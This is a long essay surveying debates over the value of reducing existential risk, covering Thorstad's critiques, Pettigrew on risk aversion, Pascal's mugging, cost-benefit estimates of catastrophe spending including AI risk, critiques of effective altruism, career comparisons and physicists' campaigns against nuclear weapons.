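Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, looks for errors in figures that advocates have published. He first criticises Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives. He says that Bostrom uses cumulative risk, the chance that humanity dies out at any time in the next billion years, although people today can only affect the risk in the next few centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an average risk of no more than about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many advocates think the risk is now. Thorstad concludes that the reduction in risk Bostrom treats as tiny is actually huge.

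This goes too far, because Bostrom's figure doesn't require anyone alive today to make the next ten million centuries safe. If later centuries will be very safe anyway, someone who lowers this century's risk by one in a hundred million raises the chance of a billion-year future by nearly as much. But the same effort achieves almost nothing if later centuries will be dangerous, so the figure does depend on something like a time of perils, an assumption Bostrom should have stated.

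The second error is to ignore background risk, meaning all the other ways humanity could die out. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed this would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent of its current level, and that such a catastrophe would mean the loss of 10<sup>16</sup> years of life (ten billion people for a million years). On one of their three estimates of the risk, each year of life saved costs between $18 and $50. Thorstad keeps these inputs but adds a constant total risk of extinction.

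| Cost per year of life | Total risk of 20 per cent a century | Total risk of 1 per cent a century |
|---|---|---|
| Biological risk falls in every century | $7,100–20,000 | $18–50 |
| Biological risk falls in this century only | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

For comparison, he estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. A donor who expects high background risk should therefore prefer those charities to this programme. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the figures in the table would still meet their standard. The correction also gets smaller as the background risk falls. At a risk of 1 per cent, the original estimate stays the same if the programme has a permanent effect.

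Thorstad's third complaint is about population. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagines ten billion people per century for another 500 million years, or 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> lives. But people in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if birth rates settle at a similar level worldwide, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That would make MacAskill's figure about two million times too high.

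The same complaint applies to futures in which civilisation spreads through space. Christian Tarsney has modelled an expansion at a tenth of the speed of light. He finds that reducing extinction risk is better than ordinary charity as long as the later risk stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. Thorstad supposes that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each new planet before moving on, which slows the expansion to a two-hundredth of the speed of light. The later risk then has to stay below about 0.15 per cent per century for Tarsney's conclusion to hold.

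Nobody can predict birth rates ten thousand years from now, and Thorstad invites readers to be uncertain about them, but that uncertainty raises the expected number of people. A reader who gives MacAskill's scenario a 1 per cent chance should still expect at least 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, about twenty thousand times as many as Geruso and Spears project. We also can't simply multiply the corrections together, because if humanity faces a 20 per cent risk every century, it will probably be gone within a few hundred years, and a slow decline in population over millennia makes little further difference.

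The corrections make a precise figure like Bostrom's hard to believe. Thorstad suspects that if writers on the subject missed three important considerations, there are probably others nobody has noticed, which could either lower or raise the value of the work.

### If the long future might be terrible

The calculations so far assume that a longer future is better. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a small chance that a longer future would be full of misery. He also questions whether we must choose whatever has the highest expected value. He imagines a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At one she is sure to see 49 new species, and at the other she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems reasonable for her to take the 49.

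Pettigrew uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for such caution by giving more weight to the worst outcomes. To find the weight of an outcome, the chooser raises the probability of doing at least that well to some power greater than one, then subtracts the probability of doing better, raised to the same power. With a power of 1.5, the birdwatcher would accept a certain 35 or so species in place of an even chance of 100.

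He then applies the theory to four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives the weights for a power of 1.5.

| Future | Value | Probability | Weight for a cautious chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99 per cent | about 98.5 per cent |
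| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1 in 100 | 1 in 67 |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, but the cautious chooser gives the miserable one nearly five times as much weight as the happy one. A donation that makes extinction less likely by one in 100,000 makes both long futures slightly more likely. On ordinary expected value, the donation gains about a billion years of extremely happy life. The cautious chooser ranks it below doing nothing, and ranks doing nothing below paying for a quiet and painless end to humanity.

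Pettigrew doesn't recommend this. He expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject the moral views he borrowed from longtermists, and he is undecided himself. But he argues that the problem doesn't only affect cautious people. Suppose a climber is roped to seven others and must decide for all of them whether to cross a dangerous slope. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because we should give extra weight to cautious people when we risk serious harm on their behalf. If so, even a donor who is willing to take risks may have to choose cautiously for humanity.

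The ranking doesn't change with the chance of extinction, but it does depend on how good the happy future is. If art, science and other achievements make that future more than about 2.5 times as valuable as its pleasures alone, the chooser in the table switches to preventing extinction. She also switches fairly readily if part of the money goes towards making the future better as well as longer. More cautious choosers need much larger changes to switch.

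The argument also depends on a one-in-ten-million chance of an enormous disaster, just as Bostrom's depends on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. If we ignore both long futures as too unlikely, the donation only shifts some probability from extinction to a mediocre future, and even the cautious chooser should approve.

People can think extinction would be good in expectation without being cautious in Pettigrew's sense, since they may believe that the future is more likely to be bad than good. Human lives have improved a great deal over the past few centuries, but as Pettigrew notes, the lives of farm animals have become much worse as their numbers have grown. If humans take such practices to other planets, or create digital minds and mistreat them, the suffering could exceed the happiness. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers some reason for optimism, arguing that some people in the future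 will probably try to do as much good as they can, while far fewer will want to do as much harm. But most of today's farm animals suffer because people are indifferent to them, not because anyone set out to hurt them, and nobody can reliably estimate how common such indifference will be.

A pandemic would kill people who want to live, so a reader who can't decide whether the far future will be good still has an ordinary reason to prevent one.

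### Pascal's mugging

A stranger stops you in the street and asks for your wallet. He has no weapon, but he promises to return tomorrow and use magic powers to give a trillion people happy lives. You are almost certain that he is lying. He keeps raising the number of lives until that number, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is telling the truth, is worth more than the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and they use the word "fanaticism" for letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh any near-certain good.

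Most of us would keep the wallet, but the principle behind that choice is hard to state. Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain. You would probably trade that for a 99 per cent chance of saving a million, and then trade that chance for a 98 per cent chance of saving a billion. If every small loss of probability is worth accepting for a large enough gain, you will eventually accept the mugger's offer. To refuse, you have to say that at some point no increase in the payoff could make up for a slightly lower chance of getting it.

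One way to do this is to put an upper limit on how good the future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a society of a hundred billion happy and free people on an unspoiled Earth. Most of us would not trade the certainty of such a society for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. But with a limit, how much good we can do today may depend on how many happy people lived in ancient societies or live on distant planets, because their happiness already counts towards the limit. A similar limit on how bad things can get is also hard to believe. There are roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach. If one happy society is about as good as the future can be, but misery gets worse with every system it fills, even a one-in-10<sup>22</sup> chance that misery fills them all could make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

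The case for reducing existential risk isn't fanatical just because each person makes a tiny difference. If a million people together lower the risk by one percentage point, each contributes a reduction of one in a hundred million, the same as in Bostrom's example. But together they have a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a catastrophe, and people insure against risks of that size. The case does become fanatical when the payoff is very unlikely, for instance when it depends on a time of perils we consider almost impossible, or on a civilisation that fills the galaxy.

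Asteroids show how the two kinds of case can overlap. In the 1990s, the United States began to fund the Space Guard Survey, which has since found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, accepts for the sake of argument that the benefits to the far future could have justified the survey. An asteroid of this size strikes about once in 6,000 centuries, and he supposes a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected one would cause extinction, so the risk of extinction is about one in six billion per century. If 10<sup>13</sup> future lives are at stake, the survey costs about $42,000 for each expected life, which is much worse than malaria nets, but if 10<sup>16</sup> are at stake, it costs about $42.

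People who refuse to act on a one-in-six-billion chance will ignore both figures. But an asteroid can do terrible damage without killing everyone. If a strike would kill a billion people and the survey would allow them to be saved, the survey costs about $420 per life, without counting anyone in the far future. That is good value, and the only small probability it relies on is the 1-in-6,000 chance that an asteroid hits us this century.

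### What a government would pay

Two recent papers make this more ordinary case for preventing catastrophes in general. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that it doesn't depend on longtermism. They also think that a democratic government can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They rely instead on standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to decide on things like road safety. In its simplest form, the most a government should pay is

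population × reduction in each person's risk of death × value of a life

If each of 340 million American lives is valued at $10 million, a programme that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten thousand would save 34,000 American lives in expectation and justify spending up to $340 billion. This calculation excludes foreigners and future generations.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones, an economist at Stanford, considers two disasters: someone using AI to make something like a deadly virus, and a superintelligent AI wiping people out itself, perhaps without malice. Jones also values a life at about $10 million. Each person should then be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over two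 decades, this comes to roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. In most of the scenarios he considers in a fuller model, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified, even with no weight on future generations.

The 5 per cent is what it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. If the money removes only a tenth of the risk, the same reasoning justifies half a per cent, and if the original risk is also a tenth as large, 0.05 per cent. Jones says that his figure depends on how effective the spending is. The investor newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario* reports some of his model's results over a ten-year period. If the assumed risk is halved, the best level of spending is still 8.3 per cent of GDP. If mitigation removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, the figure is 5.9 per cent, and if later generations count, it is 29.5 per cent.

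No one can measure the two most important inputs, the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove. If a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, Jones's reasoning justifies very little spending. The value of a life is also uncertain. Economists usually infer it from how people respond to small risks, such as the extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs, but people's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a large one.

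Jones supports his case by pointing out that the United States effectively gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent from Covid-19. At $10 million per life, removing that risk would have been worth $30,000 per person, or about a third of a year's GDP, so the country gave up far less than the formula would justify. At the rate it paid, a 1 per cent risk would justify spending about 13 per cent of one year's GDP. Spread over two decades, that is less than 1 per cent a year, which is still a great deal of money but well below 5 per cent.

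Even if these analyses are right, they don't show that a donor should put existential risk first. The programme discussed earlier, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand, saves 800,000 expected lives among the eight billion people alive today. At $3,500 per life, malaria nets would save as many for $2.8 billion. If the programme costs $100 billion, it easily passes the American government's test but is a bad choice for someone who cares equally about everyone alive today. To prefer it to nets, that person would also have to give weight to future people, which brings back the disputed calculations.

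The cost-benefit approach also leaves out most of what Parfit thought was distinctive about extinction. On this approach, a war that kills 99 per cent of the population is 99 per cent as bad as one that kills everyone. So it supports spending much more on preventing large disasters, whether or not anyone would survive them. A politician can make that case without mentioning the next billion years, and the case answers the charge of naivety when there is good evidence that the risk is real and that the money would reduce it.

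### Surviving is not the only thing that matters

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi base their case against the top-priority claim on a distinction between two ways in which an action can improve the far future. It can raise the probability P that we avoid an existential catastrophe, or it can raise K, the expected value of the future if we do. Compared with doing nothing, an action gains

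(P<sub>new</sub> − P<sub>old</sub>) × K<sub>old</sub> + P<sub>new</sub> × (K<sub>new</sub> − K<sub>old</sub>)

In their example, a world government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 per cent worse, so the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05.

Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be safe if the second part were always close to zero. That would be the case if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or about as good as it could be, as one might expect if any decent society eventually discovers what is valuable and pursues it. MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who controls everything. He might never learn what is good, or might learn it and not care, and the value of his world could fall anywhere between the extremes.

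Another reason to expect such a sharp division is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so any future without it would be almost worthless by comparison. They don't claim to know whether this is true. But even if it is, different groups may control different parts of space, and only some may use their share well. The future could then have 10 or 60 per cent of its possible value, and slightly increasing the influence of groups with better values would improve it without preventing any catastrophe.

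All this assumes that what we do now can last. Most political changes fade within a few centuries, so MacAskill and Assadi have to explain why the next ones might endure. They suggest that advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since they can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. They also think a star system may be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first settlers' values could persist there. They think some arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. They want altruists to work on any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent, including decisions about the legal rights of digital minds and the rules for settling space.

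Thorstad could object that nothing lasts very long if humanity faces a high risk of extinction every century. But an AI that could preserve a constitution for millions of years might also be able to keep humanity safe for that long, and he did not examine this route out of the time of perils. Their main point also holds in his simple model. If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, the future is worth four centuries, so making all of it 5 per cent better gains a fifth of a century. That is twice the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

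## Comparing existential-risk work with ordinary civic work

The calculations so far concern how much it is worth paying to lower a risk. A student choosing between teacher training and a job at a biosecurity charity faces a different decision, because she has only one working life and has to estimate what she herself would add in each job. People who recommend teaching may accept her view of the risk but think that ordinary work has advantages she is overlooking.

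### What ordinary work has in its favour

A lot of work on existential risk lacks the quick feedback that a job like teaching provides. A primary teacher who tries a new way of explaining fractions finds out within a week whether the class understood it. If they didn't, she tries something else, and over thirty years she corrects thousands of small mistakes. Somebody who drafts rules for AI companies can find out whether a minister adopted them, but probably not whether they made a catastrophe less likely, so he could be wrong for his whole career without noticing. Some work on existential risk does give quick feedback. Astronomers, for example, can count the asteroids they find.

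The teacher also knows which child comes to school hungry and which grandmother will help with homework. Nobody can look this up, and it would be of little use to her in another field.

A teacher is also accountable, since parents can complain about her and the head can dismiss her. Most of the people a biosecurity charity hopes to protect don't know it exists, and those not yet born can't object to anything. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, objects that the foundations that fund work on existential risk shape public life without answering to the public, and that, because charities are exempt from tax, they do so partly with money that voters could otherwise have decided how to spend. Much the same is true of a foundation that funds opera, though, and the objection doesn't apply to an official who works on pandemics for an elected government.

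Outsiders can also do harm when they don't answer to the people they help. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), McMahan defends effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of helping others, but he finds some criticisms from economists "quite forceful". For example, a foreign charity that provides what a government should may leave a dictator with more to spend on soldiers, while keeping the public contented enough not to overthrow him. A district nurse also makes mistakes, but they are smaller, and her neighbours will tell her about them.

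Many people also have special obligations to particular others. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) describes a conciliatory view on which we should first meet these obligations, as long as they are limited, and then use what remains to do as much good as we can. On this view, a graduate with no dependants might have most of her working life left for doing good, while a man who looks after a disabled brother may have to take whatever job is nearest.

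### Whose life it is

*Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (Srinivasan, 2015) reviews *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to effective altruism. Srinivasan asks what an effective altruist should do if he could spend a few hours either consoling a bereaved friend or earning money for a good charity. If he must always do the most good, he has to earn the money. If he only has to do a lot of good, he may stay with his friend as long as he does enough good elsewhere. Srinivasan thinks this second altruist has still misunderstood the situation. In her view, he should stay because his friend is in distress, regardless of how much he has given to charity.

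McMahan traces this kind of objection to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought that utilitarianism was incompatible with integrity. From the point of view of the universe, my projects and attachments matter no more than anyone else's. Williams argued that if I took up that point of view, I would become alienated from the things that make my life worth living. A woman who has wanted since childhood to be a village doctor could say that giving this up for a more useful job would mean living somebody else's life.

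McMahan replies that the argument proves too much. If the importance of my projects can release me from the duty to save a stranger, it should also release me from the duty not to kill one, whenever killing her would matter as much to them. Nobody accepts that. A defender of Williams can answer that the duty not to kill is stricter than the duty to save, as most people believe. But the defender then needs a separate argument for that difference, because "it's my life" is equally true in both cases.

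Srinivasan's example is also about how to spend an afternoon, whereas the choice here is between careers. A career takes up forty years but leaves the evenings free, so a biosecurity researcher can console her friends as well as a teacher can. The appeal to integrity matters more when someone would have to abandon a vocation or spend decades on work she dreads. Even then, it doesn't favour civic work in particular, since a physicist who has cared about preventing nuclear war since he was a boy has the same reason to work on preventing it.

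The writer Larissa MacFarquhar has a related fear that if people stop giving to research on the disease that killed a relative, and give to the most effective charity instead, this will "crush their moral roots". Singer, whose work inspired the movement, answers that effective altruists care about consequences, so they would have to change tactics if this happened. He adds that giving doesn't have to be all or nothing. His answer protects donations to the disease research in practice, but because of the results, which Srinivasan thinks is the wrong reason.

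### Injustice and the institutions behind it

In her review, Srinivasan also raises political objections. She says that MacAskill barely mentions what keeps people poor, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour. He asks what one more person or one more pound would achieve if everyone else carried on as usual, and she calls this "profoundly individualistic". He can apply this method to a conventional political career. He estimated that a politically ambitious student of politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford had about a one-in-thirty chance of becoming an MP, and put the expected value of her running for Parliament at £8 million. But nobody could supply the figures for becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary. Srinivasan suspects that a person with less conventional ambitions would not get the same approval.

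Srinivasan also worries that people will use such uncertain figures to reach the answer they want. Existential risk, and AI in particular, took up much of a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters. She asks who wouldn't want to believe "that their work is of overwhelming humanitarian significance". It is convenient for a programmer if the world's most important problem is about computers, which is a good reason for him to check the argument with people who have nothing to gain from it. Chappell points out that critics have incentives too, since a well-paid academic may prefer a moral view that rewards saying the right things over one that asks for money.

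Crary thinks effective altruists and longtermists have a deeper problem than uncertain figures. They judge an action by how much it adds to total wellbeing, which they try to assess from a detached, abstract standpoint, and she argues that nobody can recognise a systematic injustice that way. To understand what is wrong with how a society treats an Indigenous people, for example, one must know the history of the institutions involved, which work partly by keeping the suffering out of sight. Someone who counts lives without this knowledge will miss the injustice and may strengthen the institutions behind it. Crary gave an early version of this critique as career advice in a talk, *Letter to a Young Philosopher: Don't become an effective altruist* (Crary, 2020).

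Crary's main example is climate change. Ord writes that thirteen degrees of warming would be an unprecedented calamity but not an existential catastrophe. Crary objects that once we start asking whether warming would end humanity or "only" kill billions, the people it is already killing begin to seem unimportant. Those people disproportionately belong to groups that have long suffered injustice. She adds that environmental and anti-racist movements were working for a liveable future long before anyone called themselves a longtermist.

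The ranking she finds callous depends on giving great weight to future people, not just on counting lives. If we count only the people alive now, preventing a climate disaster that would kill a billion of them should take priority over preventing extinction when the disaster is more than eight times as likely and equally easy to prevent.

McMahan replies to Srinivasan that "I am neither a community nor a state", so he can decide only what he himself will do. Some people should work on reforming institutions while others help the poor directly. He says that condemning the second group is like condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not removing its causes. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about his paper on this objection, the philosopher Brian Berkey draws a similar comparison with treating a wounded soldier instead of just protesting. Catriona Mackay, quoted in 80,000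 Hours' *Systemic change becomes non-systemic change and vice versa*, suspects that almost everyone would say it is best to treat the causes of poverty, even given strong evidence that treating the symptoms worked too.

McMahan's example of the doctor is also a good defence of ordinary civic work. If a doctor may treat the wounded while others try to end the war, then a teacher may teach while others try to prevent one. Someone who uses the example to defend effective altruism can hardly criticise the teacher for ignoring the larger problem. People who work on existential risk may not need the example, because many of them are trying to change institutions through treaties, laboratory rules or the regulation of AI. Crary replies that longtermists consider only the changes that existing economic arrangements allow.

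Chappell argues that if the critics' evidence, taken as a whole, suggests that working for systemic change will do more good than saving people from malaria, effective altruists should work for systemic change. If it doesn't, the critics have no grounds for calling systemic change the better option. The evidence needn't come from controlled trials. Someone who believes that civil rights activism greatly improved society can use that history to argue for similar activism now. Chappell also notes that effective altruists are willing to estimate the value of humanity's whole future, so they can hardly refuse to estimate the harm that racism does.

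This is a good answer to people who object only that the numbers are uncertain, but a weaker one to Crary, who thinks that injustice isn't a quantity of lost wellbeing. A government that has stolen people's land owes them redress, even if the money would buy more health in another country. Chappell says that if Americans have a special obligation to resist injustice at home, much as parents have obligations to their own children, they could meet it first and then turn to effective altruism. But he doubts that justice at home should take priority when people elsewhere are in much greater need. Like the charge of misplaced priority, this disagreement is about what we owe to whom, and a better estimate of the consequences would not settle it.

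### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Crary argues that longtermists divert attention from present misery. Other critics say the same about talk of AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Researchers can test whether such talk diverts attention, because that is a claim about how people react.

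Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The participants came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich digitalisation programme. They read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate risks than the existential ones, even after reading about catastrophe. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present problems.

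The experiments are large, and they are strong evidence against the idea that hearing about extinction makes readers stop caring about biased algorithms. But they tested the effect of a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and they measured what people say concerns them rather than what a parliament debates or a foundation funds. A person can easily worry about two things, but a foundation can't spend the same million dollars on both AI safety and a hospital. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021), Crary describes a shift of money in another field, saying that groups which rate animal charities by their effectiveness have become king-makers, raising up some organisations and partly defunding others. A career is more like a budget than like a reader's attention, because a person who spends forty years on one problem can't spend them on another.

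### What one more person adds

According to Srinivasan, MacAskill supposes that a doctor in the developing world might save the equivalent of 300 lives over forty years. He also estimates that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much as one in Britain, where the many existing doctors already do most of the life-saving work. That suggests roughly three lives for the British doctor. Someone who instead went into finance and gave $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets would save about 580 lives, at $3,400 per life. At the $5,000 per life that Chappell cites, the total would be 400.

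Now take an invented programme to reduce existential risk. It employs 10,000 people, and together they lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5 per cent to 4.9. To leave out the disputes about future people, we count only the 8.2 billion alive today:

8.2 billion × 0.001 = 8.2 million expected lives

8.2 million ÷ 10,000 people = 820 expected lives each

Another career would do exactly as much good if the reduction equalled the number of lives saved in that career times 10,000, divided by 8.2 billion. The table includes a hypothetical doctor who saves 20 people.

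| Alternative career | Lives saved | Reduction in risk at which the programme breaks even (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor in Britain | 3 | 0.0004 |
| Invented doctor | 20 | 0.0024 |
| Doctor in the developing world | 300 | 0.037 |
| Financier who gives to malaria nets | 580 | 0.071 |

The programme could achieve only a fortieth of its goal and still match the hypothetical doctor. This makes the case for existential-risk work look very strong, even without the billions of years that Bostrom relies on. But the 820 is an average, and a student needs to know how much the 10,001st person would add.

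The best people and projects usually come first, so later recruits tend to add less. Suppose the reduction in risk is proportional to n<sup>b</sup>, where n is the number of people working on it. Each additional person then adds b times the average contribution. If b is a half, doubling the staff increases the reduction by only 41 per cent, and the next recruit saves 410 lives. If b is a tenth, the next recruit saves 82.

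She could also add more than the average. A campaign for a treaty may achieve nothing until it has enough supporters to win a vote. If b is one and a half, the next recruit adds 1,230 lives. Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, criticises effective altruists for assuming in their research that returns diminish, and thinks critics should focus on such methods more than on the movement's principles. Chappell sees this as a factual disagreement about particular causes, not a bias, and indeed nobody can settle the value of b in general.

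If she turns the job down, the charity will probably hire somebody else. If the runner-up would do the work 80 per cent as well, she adds only a fifth of what the post achieves, or 82 lives instead of 410. MacAskill and his colleagues once used this reasoning to excuse careers in banking, since someone else would do the harm anyway. They later conceded that what would otherwise have happened is harder to know than they had thought, because someone who goes into banking may increase the number of bankers. Likewise, a charity that can't find enough good applicants might leave the post empty, in which case she adds the full 410.

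The least certain number is the 0.1 itself. Some of the work might even make things worse, for instance if researchers published a dangerous method while trying to defend against it. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the programme lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, a 15 per cent chance that it raises it by the same amount, and a 60 per cent chance that it does nothing. The expected reduction is then 0.01 percentage points. With b at a half and a runner-up who is 80 per cent as good, the student's expected contribution is

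820 × 1/10 × 1/2 × 1/5 = about 8 lives

That is a hundredth of the figure we started with, and less than half of what the hypothetical doctor achieves. But the doctor's job would also have gone to a runner-up. If that person is also 80 per cent as good, the doctor saves only four more lives than the runner-up would have, and the student should still join the programme. If the chance of making things worse is 20 per cent instead of 15, the two careers are about equal, and at 25 per cent the programme has no expected benefit.

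Even eight lives is probably too high an estimate, because we assumed that the catastrophe would come soon enough to kill the people now alive. If it came in fifty years, many of them would already have died of something else. But someone who gives weight to future people will think the estimate is far too low.

### Confidence, feedback and fit

Two careers can have the same expected value but different amounts of evidence behind the estimates. A student who compares twenty careers and picks the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high, and the error is likely to be largest where the evidence is thinnest. So if her estimate for existential-risk work is slightly higher than for medicine, she should probably treat them as equal, but if it is fifty times higher, it could be much too high and existential-risk work would still have the higher expected value.

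Srinivasan thinks that the more uncertain the figures are, the more we have to rely on common sense about what is worth doing. Chappell answers that if someone has no idea whether an action will do more good than harm, it is hard to see much reason to take it. This applies to both the revolutionary and the AI researcher. They have to make a rough guess, but they can improve it by choosing work with intermediate results that someone else can check.

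Fit may matter more than any of this. In the example, the student adds eight lives in one job and the doctor adds four in the other, so a person who would be an outstanding doctor and a mediocre policy analyst should go into medicine. Fit is hard to judge from a questionnaire. When Srinivasan took the careers quiz on the 80,000 Hours website, it recommended consultancy. When she changed her answers to say she was bad at maths, it recommended politics. A student would learn more from doing the work for three months and then getting a frank opinion from someone who does it well.

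### Jobs on both sides of the line

The comparison also treats the two kinds of work as separate, when they often overlap. A county health officer who tests sewage for viruses has an ordinary civic job. She deals with measles and flu, reports to elected officials and finds out fairly quickly whether she has contained an outbreak. She might also be among the first to notice an engineered pandemic. Arms-control inspectors and civil servants who draft safety rules for AI do civic work too, though the adults who advised Soares to settle down and teach probably didn't have those jobs in mind.

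The health officer can pursue both aims at once. If she saves four people from ordinary diseases over her career, she has already matched the invented doctor, and anything she does to prevent extinction is an additional benefit. So a student who can't decide between helping her neighbours and protecting humanity should look first for jobs like this one. She may not find one that suits her, because a county needs a limited number of health officers and some technical AI research has no civic counterpart.

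Singer goes further and argues that ordinary good works may be about as useful for the long-run future as anything else. In a passage that Crary quotes, he says that if we are living at a turning point in history, helping people to escape poverty and get an education is as likely as almost anything to move things in the right direction, and if we aren't, "it will have been a good thing to do anyway". Civic work does have the advantage of doing good whether or not the longtermists are right, but Singer's claim about a turning point is harder to believe. A better-educated public may well choose wiser governments, but if the danger is a leak from a laboratory, inspecting laboratories looks like a more reliable way to prevent it.

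### Saving the world as a way to live

Simpson's *Moral Renegades* (2016) reviews MacAskill's book together with MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning*, a set of portraits of extreme altruists. Simpson says that both books are about whether we should try to live as morally good a life as possible, and that MacAskill answers yes.

One man spent several years helping to build effective altruism organisations. He worked twelve to fourteen hours a day, including weekends, because he calculated that in the time it took to watch a film he could raise enough money to save a child. He gave up art, girlfriends and phone calls to his mother. When he began to tire, he allowed himself films and poems again, but only to restore his energy for work. He became severely depressed, wanted to end his life, and for about three years did little but lie on a mattress. He also had a gut illness, but by his account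 the burnout came about nine months earlier. He eventually decided that nobody had imposed the obligation on him. He wanted to help people, but he also wanted to love and to dance, and he no longer thought that love and dancing had to be useful.

A woman who read his account recognised herself in it. When she considered studying anthropology out of interest, people in the movement asked her why. Another writer decided at twelve to save the world because clever people on a website said he should, and came to think this had done him a lot of damage.

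These are only anecdotes, and people who have had a breakdown are more likely to write about it than people who are quietly content. Doctors and teachers burn out too, and these anecdotes don't show who burns out more often. The first man's trouble also seems to have come from treating every hour as something he owed. He was thinking about children dying of poverty when he started, and a nurse could fall into the same habit just as easily.

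Others had better experiences. One person told the writer who had started at twelve that they had become much happier after trying to save the world, though they had done it for ethical reasons and hadn't expected to enjoy it. An economics student found that he needed to make only small changes to a career he already wanted. A man of 42 had pledged a tenth of his income and never thought he should give more, partly because he expected that nobody would want to join altruists who looked miserable.

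## Telling ambition from arrogance by what people did

People who overrate themselves should be more likely than people who only have a large aim to take risks that others will bear, dismiss warnings, and carry on after a plan has failed. We can therefore test the charge of arrogance by looking at how people who have already tried to prevent a catastrophe behaved. The charge looks mistaken for the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons and the astronomers who wanted to search for dangerous asteroids. It has more force against Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of some AI companies. Nobody has a list of everyone who tried, so we can't tell from these cases how often such people succeed.

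### Physicists against the bomb

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic test, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago sent the US government a report urging it not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. James Franck chaired the group, which included Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the government to look into atomic weapons. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place and then seek an agreement on international control. Otherwise they expected an arms race, in which other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union could take as long as twenty years, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949, with some help from spies.

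The government rejected the advice, and after the war the scientists took their case to the public. By the end of 1945 they had founded a journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and a federation to lobby Congress. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, told President Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist".

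The campaigners' clearest success was at home. The War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large say over atomic research. The scientists lobbied hard against it, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. But the scientists failed in their main aim, which was international control. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on it, and between them went on to build tens of thousands of warheads.

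In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American and Soviet scientists had been discussing arms control at the Pugwash conferences since 1957, and more than 9,000 scientists had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition against testing. The governments had other reasons to sign, including the Cuban missile crisis the year before and public alarm about fallout. The campaigners deserve some of the credit for the test ban, but nobody can say how much, let alone whether they prevented a nuclear war.

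Some people who shared their fears were far too confident. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a physicist, told an audience of American scientists that if the arms race continued, some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. The arms race continued, but none of the bombs went off.

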